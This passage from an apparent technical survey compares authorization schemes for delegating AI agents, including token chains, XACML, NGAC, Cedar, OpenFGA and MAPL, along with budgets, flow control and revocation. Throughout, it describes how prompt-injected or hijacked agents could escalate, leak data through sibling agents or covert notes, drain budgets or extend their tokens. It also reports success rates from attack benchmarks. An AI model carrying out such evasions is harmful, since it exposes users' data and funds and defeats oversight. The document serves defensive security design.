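When Planner derives a token for Researcher, its own token keeps working. Neil Madden raised this on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in June 2026. He pointed out that adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous tag, so the recipient can't go back to the broader version. In Niyikiza's design, the recipient also gets the parent tokens, and Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from presenting one of them.

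Niyikiza defends the design in a reply signed Niki (2026). An agent that coordinates others often needs to create several narrow tokens while keeping its own authority, and Reader can't use Planner's token without Planner's private key. Niyikiza concedes that the design lacks the resistance macaroons have and promises to add the comparison to the draft.

This answers Madden's question as long as each agent's key stays separate, which the design requires but has no way to check. Planner, Researcher and Reader may be three conversations with the same model on one server. Reader already has a copy of Planner's token. If all three agents can also reach the same stored keys, an instruction injected into Reader's document could lead Reader to sign with Planner's key. A macaroon would protect Ana better in one respect, because Reader never receives the earlier tags. But if the same server also stores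 Planner's macaroon, Reader could take that instead. Both designs therefore need software outside the model to isolate the agents' credentials.

Niyikiza relies on short expiry times and leaves earlier withdrawal to other documents, while Asor adds an optional list of revoked tokens.

### What a valid token still allows

Niyikiza lists misuse of legitimate authority among the threats the tokens don't stop. For example, a purchase prompted by a planted sentence still passes if it is within Researcher's $200 limit. The draft leaves this to rate limits, logs and behaviour monitoring. Asor is right that prompt injection can't make an agent exceed its parent's authority, but that covers only attempts to exceed Ana's limits.

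A misled agent can even use attenuation to help an attacker. If Planner's and Researcher's tokens allow any payee, Researcher could sign a child token that permits payments only to the attacker's account. This permission is strictly narrower than Researcher's own, so every comparison succeeds. Niyikiza acknowledges that an enforcement point must trust each intermediate agent's choices, and gives this as a reason for limiting delegation depth.

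The tokens help with the confused deputy problem if the deputy stops using its own rights. When Reader asks the reporting service for salaries, the service should query the payroll database with a token derived from Reader's. The query would then fail because Reader has no payroll access. But deriving a token takes another hop, and Reader has none left, so even a legitimate request for third-quarter figures would fail. Ana would have to count services as well as agents when she sets the hop limit. Niyikiza recommends leaving some margin, because an agent that can't pass on a narrower token may share a broader one.

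### Long chains and older services

Niyikiza estimates that one token usually takes 1 to 4 KB, so Ana's three would take 3 to 12 KB. Access tokens normally travel in a request's header, where common web servers and proxies allow only 4 to 8 KB. The draft therefore recommends putting the chain in the request body. It doesn't define a standard place for it there, so two companies would still have to agree on one.

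The chain also shows Reader more than its own permission, because Reader has to send every token above its own, and the signatures prevent changes but don't hide the contents. If Reader belongs to an outside firm, that firm learns that Planner can make payments of up to $500, which tools Planner uses and how the work is divided. If a central server issued a fresh token at each hop, Reader would need to see only its own limits.

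Both drafts require enforcement points to refuse constraint types they don't recognise, so one specialised constraint in Planner's token can make the whole chain unusable at a service that hasn't implemented it. Niyikiza's draft lists a working implementation by Tenuo, the company Niyikiza is affiliated with. This shows that the algorithm can run, but not that independently written services would produce the same results.

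Existing services could stay unchanged if a gateway in front of them verified the chain. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar arrangement in SUDP, where a custodian keeps the service's credentials, validates the user's approval and carries out only the operation the user approved. For Ana, the gateway would check all three tokens and then fetch summary.pdf under its own login. But the gateway would need access to every file that any agent might request, so a mistake in its checks could expose all of them. The gateway also protects nothing if agents can still reach the file store directly.

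## Can existing policy engines follow a chain of agents?

With a token chain, the rules arrive at the file store with the request. Many companies instead keep their rules in a policy engine, which makes access decisions for many applications. The file store sends a description of each request to the engine, which decides using its current rules and data. Under this arrangement, called central evaluation, Reader only has to prove its identity, and Ana can change Reader's limits while Reader is working. But the engine can't apply limits from higher up the chain unless its data includes the chain.

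### What the engine knows about Reader

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as "finance analyst", and assigns principals to those roles. If Planner and Reader both have the role "finance agent", the engine gives them the same permissions. Giving each agent its own role would allow them to have different limits, but the engine would still have no record that Reader's permission came from Researcher.

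Attribute-based access control tests attributes of the principal, action, resource and circumstances. It can confine Reader to summary.pdf until 13:00. It can also test Planner and Researcher, but only if someone adds their attributes to the request.

Relationship-based access control stores relationships in a graph and derives permissions from paths through it. The graph can hold "Ana may view the folder", "Planner acts for Ana" and "Researcher acts for Planner", so it includes the chain of agents. Ibrahim and Li point out that the graph can also represent roles as groups, and many attribute tests as conditions on relationships.

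### XACML and the right to issue policies

XACML is a standard attribute-based policy language, available since 2003. An XACML request lists attribute names and values for the subject, action, resource and environment (Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues, *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards*, 2016). The engine finds the matching policies and resolves any conflict with a combining rule, such as "any permit wins".

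The standards body behind XACML added delegation chains in a draft extension, OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2014). Under this profile, a policy can name its issuer, and the engine trusts only policies that have none. An access policy allows an action. An administrative policy allows someone to issue further policies. Ana's company could store these four:

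1. No issuer: Ana may issue policies about files in /finance.
2. Issued by Ana: Planner may issue policies about files in /finance/q3 until 14:00, with a maximum depth of 2.
3. Issued by Planner: Researcher may issue policies about files in /finance/q3.
4. Issued by Researcher: Reader may read /finance/q3/summary.pdf until 13:00.

At 12:30, Reader asks for summary.pdf. Policy 4 permits this, but Researcher issued that policy, so the engine checks whether Researcher may issue a policy that lets Reader read summary.pdf. Policy 3 allows that. The same check succeeds for Planner under policy 2 and for Ana under policy 1. Since policy 1 has no issuer, the search ends and Reader gets the file. As in SecPAL, the engine checks the actual request at every link, so it would discard any policy that Researcher issued for payroll.xlsx.

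The maximum depth works as Ana intends. The engine counts the policies below hers on the path, including the access policy. Policies 4 and 3 reach the limit of two, so a chain to a fourth agent would be too long. Delegating access and using it are separate rights, because policy 2 lets Planner issue policies but not read files. However, Planner could issue a policy that names itself as the reader, unless Ana excludes it as a reader.

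If a policy fails to evaluate, the profile also requires the engine to trace the issuer's authority before the error can affect the result. Otherwise, an agent with no authority over a file could sabotage the file store by submitting a broken policy that triggers the store's error handling.

If Ana changes departments at 11:00, the outcome depends on the engine's mode. In "current" mode, the engine uses the issuer's attributes at the time of the request, so a policy that depends on Ana's department stops working. In "historic" mode, it uses the attributes she had when she issued the policy, so Reader keeps its access. OASIS requires an engine to use one mode throughout. The company can therefore choose either Ibrahim and Li's live check or Tallam's rule.

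### Why XACML lost its limits on intermediaries

In early drafts of the profile, a policy could restrict what its delegate granted and also what kinds of policy the next delegate could authorize. In OASIS's *Reactivating the Admin & Delegation discussion*, a 2015 mailing-list thread, Erik Rissanen, one of the profile's editors, explains why the committee removed the second kind of restriction. It made whether one policy supported another depend on the rest of the path, so the engine might have to try every order in which the policies could form a chain. Ten policies have more than 3.6 million orders. The problem was NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

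Without these restrictions, the engine can test each pair of policies separately and then search for a path. A participant in the thread describes a search whose worst-case work grows with the square of the number of policies. Without them, Ana can still limit which files the chain covers, who may finally read them and how deep the chain goes. But she can't require every agent that passes access on below Planner to be on the company's register, a condition that SecPAL can express.

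Finding a chain is harder than checking one. If Reader submitted its policies in order, the engine could check them in a single pass, including any limits on intermediaries. The profile already allows a request to carry policies, with signatures to identify their issuers. In a chain of signed tokens, the agents also supply the path, so the verifier doesn't have to search for it.

The profile attracted little interest. In a 2014 message to the OASIS list, its editor saw no market demand for it, and a participant in the 2015 thread could name only one person who wanted to use it. This supports the suspicion that low demand held back delegation languages generally, though it reflects only the impressions of a few committee members. Ferraiolo and colleagues also find the profile incomplete, because a company must establish the origin of trusted policies by other means and can't use the delegation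 model to control who modifies existing access policies.

### NGAC

Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) is a US standard whose current edition is INCITS's *Next Generation Access Control (NGAC)* (2020). It stores policy as a graph of users, files and the groups that contain them. *NIST NGAC Presentation*, a set of notes on a talk by Roberts and Ferraiolo, lists four kinds of relation. An assignment puts a user or file into a group, an association gives a group of users rights over a group of files, a prohibition takes rights away, and an obligation changes the graph when a specified event occurs.

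In NGAC, the engine must approve any change to the policy. To give Planner access to /finance/q3, Ana asks to add a relation to the graph, and the engine checks her right to do so with the same decision function it uses for files. An administrator can delegate or withhold such rights down to a single element of the graph. Ferraiolo and colleagues contrast this with XACML, which manages its policies through a separate interface. They also find that NGAC, unlike XACML, can efficiently list who can reach a given file, so Ana could see which agents have access to summary.pdf before the job starts.

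NGAC fits some of Ana's limits better than others. An obligation could remove Researcher's right to send messages outside the company as soon as Researcher reads the finance folder, and NGAC supports several history-based rules that XACML can't express. But NGAC policies don't take the environment into account, so a 14:00 expiry would need an outside component to change the graph at that time. Ferraiolo and colleagues also concede that XACML handles rules with numbers better, such as a purchase rule that adds a credit limit to an account balance. The comparison discloses that Ferraiolo sits on the NGAC working group.

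In the NIST draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list NGAC among the standards they are considering for a demonstration project. They call it suitable for agents because it supports delegation, least privilege and policy changes triggered by events, but they give no example or test to support this. They limit the first project to agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

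### Cedar with delegation stored as data

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts the rules need. *Delegation as Data* (Windley, 2026) demonstrates how to add delegation without writing new rules for each job. When an agent called OpenClaw creates a subagent, it also creates a record of the subagent's permitted actions and limits, such as file paths and a lifetime. The Cedar rules stay the same and test whatever is in the record. A rule for reading files might look like this:

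```
permit (principal is SubAgent, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { context.isDelegated &&
       context.delegatedActions.contains("read") &&
       resource in context.delegatedFolder };
```

When the subagent acts, the enforcement point looks up the record for its session, rejects the request if the record has expired, and checks that the record includes the action. It then adds the record's contents to the context and sends the request to Cedar. Subagents have their own principal type, so a rule written for full agents doesn't apply to them by accident.

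If agents wrote new rules as they ran, one bad rule could open access for everyone, whereas with fixed rules a bad record affects one session. The company can also analyse fixed rules once with Cedar's comparison tools, but that analysis doesn't cover the code that finds the record and checks its expiry. The expiry check could move into the rules if the enforcement point passed in the current time as another fact, since Cedar doesn't read the system clock.

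The demonstration covers a single delegation with one policy engine. Windley states that an agent cannot delegate authority it lacks, but none of the enforcement steps he lists checks the subagent's record against its parent's rights. For Ana's chain, the enforcement point would have to gather Planner's, Researcher's and Reader's records, and something would have to test the request against all three. If the enforcement point looked up only Reader's record, a mistake by Researcher could give Reader more authority than Ana allowed. Windley also leaves open whether a delegation should need approval, because the demonstration only enforces the scope that the delegating agent chose.

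### A graph that contains the delegations

Google's Zanzibar system popularised a simple form of relationship-based control. It stores short entries such as "Ana is a viewer of folder q3" and answers a request by checking whether the entries connect the principal to the resource. OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, can also attach conditions to entries. Ibrahim and Li use it to add agents on top of a company's existing permissions without changing those permissions for people.

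The overlay adds agents, sessions and scopes as object types. The `delegatee` relation connects a user to an agent, or one agent to another. The engine follows these connections from agent to agent to find every agent that can act for a given user, a set known as the closure of the relation. A session represents one running instance of an agent. A scope represents an area of work, such as a project or department, and can contain smaller scopes.

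For Ana's job, the graph would include these entries:

```
folder:q3         viewer      Ana
Ana               delegatee   Planner       (until 14:00)
Planner           delegatee   Researcher
Researcher        delegatee   Reader        (until 13:00)
session:s3        actor       Reader
scope:q3-report   holder      session:s3
folder:q3         in_scope    scope:q3-report
```

The rule for viewing a folder is

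viewers = people with access ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents acting for those people).

An agent therefore needs both a path of delegations from a person who may view the folder and an active session in the folder's scope or a scope that contains it. At 12:30, Reader has both. At 13:15, the condition on its last delegation fails, so Reader drops out of the closure. If Ana loses her own access at 11:00, all three agents lose theirs, unless somebody else with access has delegated to them.

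These entries give Reader the whole folder, but Ana's third row allows only summary.pdf. Files inherit the scope of the folder that contains them, so the company would have to put summary.pdf in its own folder with a smaller scope and place Reader's session in that scope. The overlay doesn't check that Reader's scope lies within Researcher's, because Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to the policy designer. If the software that creates sessions put Reader in a scope for the whole finance department, Reader could view every finance folder that Ana can.

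The published `delegatee` relation doesn't specify a permission either. In Ibrahim and Li's coding example, one agent receives a delegation to read documents and another receives a delegation to change a repository. If the user holds both rights, only the agents' scopes or conditions on the connections can distinguish the two agents.

A designer can limit depth to a small fixed number of hops by replacing the closure with a series of relations that each follow one more connection. This is awkward because it builds the number into the schema, the fixed list of types and relations. If Ana wanted two further hops and Ben wanted four, the designer would need extra relations to keep their limits separate.

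### What the proofs guarantee

Ibrahim and Li prove that, with the overlay, existing users can reach exactly what they could reach before. They also prove that whenever the overlay gives an agent a permission, some person has that permission, a chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable scope.

The proofs rest on six assumptions. The overlay's names must be new to the company's schema, and no agent may already appear there as an ordinary user. Delegations must start from people, and those people must have the permission they delegate. If a permission passes down from a folder to its contents in the overlay, it must do so in the original rules too. The rules must not refer to each other in circles that the engine can't resolve. A designer can check most of this before deployment. The proofs don't establish that the entries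 are true, so a forged delegation in the graph counts as valid.

The engine also doesn't require the three facts to belong to the same job. Suppose Ben uses Reader too. He isn't allowed to view payroll, but he works with other files in the payroll scope, so his job gives Reader a session there. Reader is still acting for Ana elsewhere, and Ana is allowed to view payroll. When Ben's instance of Reader requests the salaries, the engine finds a person with access (Ana), a chain from Ana to Reader, and an active session in the payroll scope, so it allows the request and Ben gets the salaries.

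This is a confused deputy, and it satisfies the theorem. Ibrahim and Li describe a session as an agent acting under a specific delegation, but their schema records only the agent. Adding the delegation to the session and requiring the chain to match it would prevent this. Giving each job its own agent identity would also work, but would create more identities to manage.

### The cost of the overlay

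Ibrahim and Li tested the overlay on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations per scenario, with and without the overlay, on one computer with 16 GB of memory. In the runs with the overlay, 80% of the operations were checks and 20% were writes. Each write added a delegation, a session and a place in a scope.

| Scenario | Entries without → with overlay | Median check | Mean check time |
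|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Drive | 120 → 150 | 2.0 → 2.2 ms | 1.10 times as long |
| Largest Drive | 766,600 → 786,300 | 5.3 → 6.8 ms | 2.20 times as long |
| Smallest Slack | 90 → 120 | 2.0 → 2.0 ms | 1.01 times as long |
| Largest Slack | 373,300 → 386,700 | 3.7 → 4.5 ms | 2.16 times as long |

The largest Drive scenario had 1,000 users and 500 agents. Median write times ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 ms, and memory use rose by at most 20%. These times are short for an agent that spends seconds on each step. In the large scenarios, the mean rose much more than the median because a minority of checks became far slower. Those slow checks would matter in a file store with a strict time limit.

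The delegation chains in the test data had at most three hops, the length of Ana's chain, so the results don't show how the engine handles longer ones. Ibrahim and Li checked a small set of decisions by hand and otherwise measured only speed, so the benchmark would not have exposed a problem like Ben's.

### MAPL

MAPL, the policy language in *Authenticated Workflows*, builds attenuation into the way policies combine. A policy has an identifier, an optional parent, a list of allowed resources, a list of denied resources and a set of constraints. Constraints can limit a tool's arguments or require attestations, which are signed statements that an earlier step has finished. Reader's policy could be as short as this:

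```
{"policy_id": "agent:reader",
 "extends": "agent:researcher",
 "resources": ["data:finance:q3:summary.pdf"]}
```

The word `extends` may suggest that Reader gets something extra, but a MAPL child can only lose permissions. If each policy consists of allowed resources R, denied resources D and constraints C, the enforcement point combines parent and child as

(R₁ ∩ R₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, the stricter of C₁ and C₂).

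A resource must be on both allowed lists and on neither denied list, so adding a policy never widens access and no descendant can undo a denial. The enforcement point also combines the caller's policy with the resource's own policy, so the file store's owner can impose limits without coordinating with Ana.

Attestations let a policy control the order of steps. Ana could require a signed "analysis done" statement before any agent sends the report. This is more reliable than asking the agent whether it has finished the analysis, though the signature proves only that the analysis ran, not that it was done well.

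MAPL's combination rule can be too permissive in two cases. For numeric limits, it takes the smaller value, which is correct for a maximum, since $200 is stricter than $500, but wrong for a minimum. If Ana required at least three approvals and Planner's policy required only one, the rule would keep the looser requirement, so an implementation has to distinguish maximums from minimums. MAPL also treats a missing policy as adding no constraints. If Reader's policy failed to load, only the remaining policies would apply, and Reader could end up with everything Researcher has. Refusing the request would be safer.

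*Authenticated Workflows* also claims that MAPL needs only about log M + N policies for M users and N resources, where a conventional engine would need M × N rules. The logarithm comes from arranging people in a hierarchy, and it is the number of levels that apply to one person. If each group has its own policy, though, someone must write as many policies as there are groups. With groups of 16, a company of 4,096 people has three levels but 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 groups. Ana's chain would also need a policy for each agent, and another job with different limits would need more.

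### MAPL's test results

Rajagopalan of MACAW Security and Rao of ROOST report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and never blocked a legitimate operation. They designed the tests as well as the system. The cases repeat 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across agent frameworks and configurations, so they amount to far fewer than 174 independent attacks. The result shows that the enforcement point applied its policies correctly in these cases, but it can't show that a company would write the right policies. For example, a rule that denies paths containing "credential" doesn't protect a password file whose path lacks that word.

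The more important gap for delegation is that the paper offers only a proof sketch, and no dedicated test, for the case in which one agent in a chain turns against another. The paper sorts attacks into eight categories and implements tests for six. Multi-agent attacks are one of the two categories it leaves out, on the argument that each enforcement point checks requests independently. The tool-chaining tests do include a confused-deputy pattern.

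Speed is less of a concern. Creating a signature took about 0.1 ms and checking one took slightly less. Combining policies three to five levels deep took under 0.1 ms. Checking a local tool call took less than 1 ms in total, unless the company added a language model to judge the request, which took 150 to 500 ms.

### Live checks or self-contained credentials?

Ibrahim and Li are only partly right to object that a token's contents stay fixed while an agent's circumstances change. The text of a caveat such as "time ≤ 13:00" is fixed, but the file store tests it against the current time, and it can test the caller's network in the same way. A token doesn't reflect changes that the file store can't observe, such as Ana's move to another department, which is recorded in the personnel system.

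Supporters of self-contained credentials worry instead that the central server may be unreachable. Niyikiza's argument against OAuth's token exchange applies equally to an engine that must record every delegation before it takes effect.

| Event | Live central check | Self-contained credential |
|---|---|---|
| Ana loses access to /finance/q3 at 11:00 | Reader's next request fails | Reader keeps its access until 13:00, unless the file store looks up Ana's rights |
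| Researcher needs to delegate during an outage | It can't, because the engine has to record the hop | It signs a narrower token itself |
| Reader requests a file during an outage | The file store has to refuse or rely on an old answer | The file store verifies the chain itself |
| An outside data vendor receives a payment request | The vendor has to query an engine at Ana's company | The vendor needs the issuer's public key and the same constraint rules |

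Credentials and central engines can both be adjusted to reach much the same compromise. Credentials can expire quickly, so that an outdated permission lasts only a few minutes. But if Planner's root token lasts five minutes, Planner has to return to the issuing server every five minutes, and a longer outage stops the work. With a central engine, the file store can cache recent answers and keep running through an outage, but an answer cached for five minutes is as outdated as a five-minute token. Any system that decides without contacting a server has to rely on old information, and the company can only choose how old that information may be.

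Within one company, the speed of policy checks is rarely the deciding factor. Ibrahim and Li reported a median check time of less than 7 ms, while *Authenticated Workflows* gives a range of 50 to 500 ms for model calls and other network operations.

The better argument for credentials is that they work across organisations, but its strength depends on which party is outside. If Reader belongs to another firm and the file is in Ana's company, a central check still works, because the company's file store queries the company's own engine. Reader's firm only needs a way to prove Reader's identity and register its delegations. If the resource is outside, as with the data vendor, the vendor would have to connect to a separate engine for every customer and rely on each one being available. Ibrahim and Li set this case aside by assuming a central trust domain, and Windley leaves delegation between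 domains to capability tokens and other signed credentials.

Several designs combine the two approaches. In Ibrahim and Li's architecture, tokens can carry statements such as "this agent has a delegation from Ana", which a trusted component verifies and writes into the graph. In *Authenticated Workflows*, each enforcement point checks signatures and policies locally but gets keys and policies from a central registry and store. The paper describes this as needing no centralized infrastructure, yet its security proof assumes that those central services are trustworthy. If those services went down, local checks would stop once an enforcement point needed a key or policy it didn't already have.

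For Ana, the most useful combination would be a signed chain plus a live check wherever possible. Reader would present its three tokens, and the file store would verify them and then query the company's engine to confirm that Ana still has access to the folder. Both tests would have to succeed, so the live check could never give Reader more access than its token allows. The company could also set different outage rules for different actions. If the engine were down, Reader could open summary.pdf with its tokens alone, while a $180 payment would wait until the engine was running again.

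## How are shared budgets, forbidden combinations and withdrawn permissions enforced?

A signed chain with a live check of Ana's access still tests each request against only one line of delegations. Suppose Planner delegates to three Researchers and gives them a $500 limit each. Each permission is no wider than Planner's own, so all three pass the subsumption check, and together the Researchers can spend $1,500.

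Suppose a Researcher agent delegates to two others, Reader and Mailer. Reader may open finance files but may not send mail, and Mailer may send mail outside the company but may not open files. Neither can leak the financial data alone, but if Reader sends a summary to Researcher and Researcher passes it to Mailer, the data can leave the company without any agent exceeding its permissions. Attenuation doesn't prevent this because it checks each agent's permissions against its parent's without comparing siblings.

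### One budget, three spenders

Credential formats mostly rely on other software to enforce the total. Asor leaves any limit on the number of children a token can have to the issuing infrastructure. But Planner signs its child tokens itself, so the issuer may never learn how many there are. The Agent Identity Protocol's tokens carry a dollar ceiling that falls along the chain, but *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that the ceiling applies to each token separately. *Bounded Agents* goes further by having each child inherit the amount its parent has already used. However, its proof compares an agent only with the agents above it, so it doesn't cover three siblings that start from the same figure.

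*MAGIQ* (2026), a governance system for agents, keeps a central counter for each pair of agents and lowers it by one whenever they open a session. This limits how often Planner can contact each Researcher, but not what the three do in total. The published test also appears to be a mistake, because it requires the counter to be no higher than its starting value, which is always true of a counter that only falls. *Matoi* (2026) states the rule Ana needs. Software must evaluate a shared budget over the joint history of all the workers, and each new action must fit within what remains.

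The simplest way to follow that rule is to split the money. Planner gives the Researchers $200, $200 and $100, and its own balance falls to zero in the same step. Each share needs one trusted record of its balance, or a Researcher could spend the same $200 at two vendors. The drawback is that if the first Researcher needs only $50, its other $150 sits unused while the third runs out.

A shared counter avoids this, but a naive one fails. If $150 remains and two payment servers read the counter at the same moment, both can approve a $100 purchase. Zhou and Zhang therefore make the check and the reservation one indivisible step. The counter sets aside the most a payment could cost before the request goes out, and releases any difference when the receipt arrives. With Researchers A, B and C, Ana's $500 might move like this:

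| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job starts | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| A reserves $180 | $320 | $180 | $0 |
| B reserves $200 | $120 | $380 | $0 |
| C asks for $130 and the counter refuses | $120 | $380 | $0 |
| A's vendor confirms a charge of $165 | $135 | $200 | $165 |
| C asks again and reserves $130 | $5 | $330 | $165 |
| B's payment times out | $5 | $330 | $165 |

The counter keeps the $200 reserved after the timeout because B can't tell whether its vendor never received the request or took the money and lost the reply. If the counter released the $200, A could spend it, and then B's original payment could complete, bringing the total to $695.

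Zhu and Wang's scheme keeps the money reserved until it receives either a signed receipt or signed proof that the payment did not happen and never will. Before issuing that proof, the payment gateway must permanently block the old request, because a delayed message could otherwise still trigger the payment. If neither arrives, the company has to count the $200 as spent, even though the vendor may have charged nothing.

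Retries are harder to handle with agents than with ordinary software, which repeats a failed request under the same identifier so that the vendor can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may react to a timeout by changing the arguments, splitting the purchase or switching tools, which makes the new request look unrelated to the old one. Reservations still keep total spending within the budget, because the new attempt needs its own reservation, but Ana may end up with two copies of the same dataset.

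Zhu and Wang prove that spending stays within the budget despite crashes, lost messages and broken connections. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the gateway, that the gateway's records are reliable, and that no vendor can charge more than the reserved maximum. The last assumption fails for services that report usage only afterwards and have no enforceable cap.

The tests are small. A model checker explored all 16,592 states of a model with two budget units and two actors and found no violation. A prototype stayed within budget in ten runs, during which the researchers killed its processes nine times. When they deliberately added a refund after a timeout, the checks caught the error. Delegation between servers requires moving budget from one server's records to another's. That step has a proof, but the prototype never performed it. The scheme also doesn't stop a hijacked Researcher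 from reserving money for pointless purchases until the others have none. Zhu and Wang suggest capping what each child can reserve.

### Rules over the history of a run

Payments can be tracked with a running total. Preventing Mailer from sending outside mail after Reader has read confidential data needs a history-based rule of the kind Tallam requires, because an engine that decides each request independently will permit the mail.

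*Bounded Agents* records which types of action have occurred in a session and holds a list of forbidden pairs, such as reading mail and sending mail outside. An agent can add pairs to the list when it delegates but can't remove any. Before each action, the system checks whether the action would complete a forbidden pair. It also forbids ordered sequences of actions to cover longer routes, such as reading a file, writing its contents elsewhere and then sending them to a colleague.

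Its central theorem is that no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if three conditions hold. Every prohibited outcome must require at least one of the listed pairs, the list must stay fixed during the session, and the system must admit actions one at a time. Without the last condition, the system could admit both Reader's read and Mailer's message before recording either.

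The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The evaluation inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model followed an injected instruction. Without the defence, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the domain, compared with none when the defence was on. The system also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests. A full check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of calls on an idle laptop.

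Those zeros show that the enforcement works when the list is right. Removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeed, and a company writing its own list has no benchmark to reveal a missing pair. Even with the full list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks succeeded, because one permitted action was enough to do the damage.

The protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed, by 13.9 percentage points across 949 AgentDojo combinations of task and attack, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. The user's declared purpose can permit a forbidden pair of actions, which is necessary for a job such as mailing figures to an auditor. The pair then stays permitted for the rest of the session, even if the message goes to somebody else, so other checks have to catch a wrong recipient. The history covers only one session, so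 an agent that reads the accounts in one session and sends mail in the next passes both checks.

### Following the data

A more exact rule would block outside mail only if it contains finance data. According to Zhou and Zhang, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, evaluate policies in Datalog over a graph of events. The following rules are a simplified illustration of the idea:

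```
finance(E) :- opens(E, File), within(File, "/finance").
finance(E) :- feeds(D, E), finance(D).
deny(E)    :- mails(E, To), outside(To), finance(E).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capitalised name can stand for any value. Under the first two rules, an event involves finance data if it opens a finance file or uses the output of another event that involves finance data. The third rule is the prohibition.

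| Event | What happens | Uses output of | Finance data? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher opens a vendor's public price list | none | no | allow |
| 2 | Mailer sends the vendor a question about a price | 1 | no | allow |
| 3 | Reader opens /finance/q3/summary.pdf | none | yes, by the first rule | allow |
| 4 | Reader sends Researcher a summary | 3 | yes, by the second rule | allow |
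| 5 | Mailer sends the vendor a comparison of its prices with the company's spending | 1 and 4 | yes, by the second rule | deny |

Before event 5 goes out, the enforcement point adds it to the graph as a proposal. Event 3 opened a file in /finance, event 4 used the output of event 3, and event 5 would use the output of event 4, so all three involve finance data. Since event 5 is also mail to an outsider, the third rule denies it. Checking each agent's history separately would miss this, because Mailer never opened a finance file.

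*Bounded Agents* would stop the job sooner. If the forbidden pair were "read" and "send outside", it would refuse event 2, although the price list is public. If the pair were narrowed to "read finance" and "send outside", it would allow event 2 but refuse event 3, because forbidden pairs in *Bounded Agents* apply in either order.

The difficulty is knowing which events use which outputs. Suppose Researcher now drafts a harmless thank-you note to the vendor. Reader's summary is already in Researcher's working text, and nobody can tell from outside whether the model drew on it. If the monitor assumes that it didn't, a misled Researcher could hide the figures in such a note. Assuming that it did is safe, but the rule then blocks the note and anything else Researcher writes to outsiders after event 4.

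SEAgent, a 2026 system by Ji, Wu and colleagues, matches patterns in a graph of interactions between agents and tools. Zhou and Zhang group it with Palumbo and colleagues' work and say that both depend on a monitor that observes every relevant event and on accurate recorded facts. They compare the designs, not their measured performance. *Bounded Agents* cites a reported success rate of 0% for data theft against SEAgent. It also reports its own simulation of SEAgent, in which 1.7% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded, as did 60% of the attacks in a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. That comparison is unfair to SEAgent, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the simulation recorded only the highest sensitivity level reached in a session and left out most of the graph.

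Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data. A value from /finance carries the label "finance", and anything computed from it inherits the label. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which uses such labels and also separates planning from data processing. The plan comes from the user's trusted request. A special interpreter carries it out, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks the policy at each tool call.

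If summary.pdf contains a planted command to mail the accounts to a stranger, the command can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. The thank-you note can also be sent, provided the interpreter builds it only from the vendor's name. The approach suits jobs whose steps follow from Ana's request, but works less well when Researcher has to read a document to find out what to do next, because the document is then supposed to influence the plan.

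Multi-CaMeL (2026) extends CaMeL's separation to several agents by sending instructions and data between them through separate channels. Text from Reader's document, including the planted sentence that travels up the chain inside a summary, would then stay out of the part of Researcher that makes plans. LLMbda, a formal model of agent conversations, has machine-checked proofs about how far a change in protected inputs can affect visible outputs, though they hold only within that model. GAAP records disclosures across tasks, which could help against an attacker who splits a leak between sessions.

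A policy also needs a way to remove labels. Ana's report contains finance data, so a strict rule would prevent anyone from ever mailing it to the auditors. Declassification is a policy decision to release restricted data under stated conditions. If those conditions are too broad, the data leaks even if the interpreter tracked it perfectly. If a model assigns the labels, as one does for risk labels in the 2026 system SafeFlow, the system records any incorrect judgement as fact.

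### Withdrawing a permission

At 12:01, Ana realises that the report is no longer needed and stops the job. Asor's tokens expire within seconds or minutes, and Asor also offers an optional status list, a published file that records which tokens are still valid. The file store keeps a copy of the list and checks every token in the chain against it, so marking Planner's token as revoked also blocks Researcher and Reader.

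The delay depends on how often the company publishes the list and how long the file store keeps its copy. Say the company publishes every five minutes and the file store keeps each copy for ten. If the file store downloads the 12:00 edition at 12:04, it won't fetch a new copy until 12:14, even though Ana's change appears at 12:05. In the worst case, the delay is the sum of the two periods, or 15 minutes.

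| Arrangement | Reader loses access at | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The file store queries a live server for each request | 12:01 | none |
| Status list, with the file store online | 12:14 | 13 minutes |
| Status list, but the file store goes offline at 12:10 and keeps using its old copy | 13:00, when Reader's token expires | 59 minutes |
| No list; Reader has a five-minute token from 11:58, which Researcher doesn't renew | 12:03 | 2 minutes |
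| No list; Researcher keeps signing new five-minute tokens for Reader | 14:00, when Researcher's token expires | 119 minutes |

The last row shows a weakness in Asor's advice to keep the tokens at the end of the chain especially short-lived. Researcher can renew Reader's token without contacting anyone, and a hijacked Researcher has good reason to do so. Short lifetimes therefore guarantee a quick stop only if the tokens higher up also expire quickly and renewing them requires a server that has received Ana's decision.

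Stopping Reader alone is harder, because a token that Researcher signs offline has an entry in the status list only if somebody arranged one in advance. Without that entry, the company has to revoke Researcher's token, which stops Researcher too.

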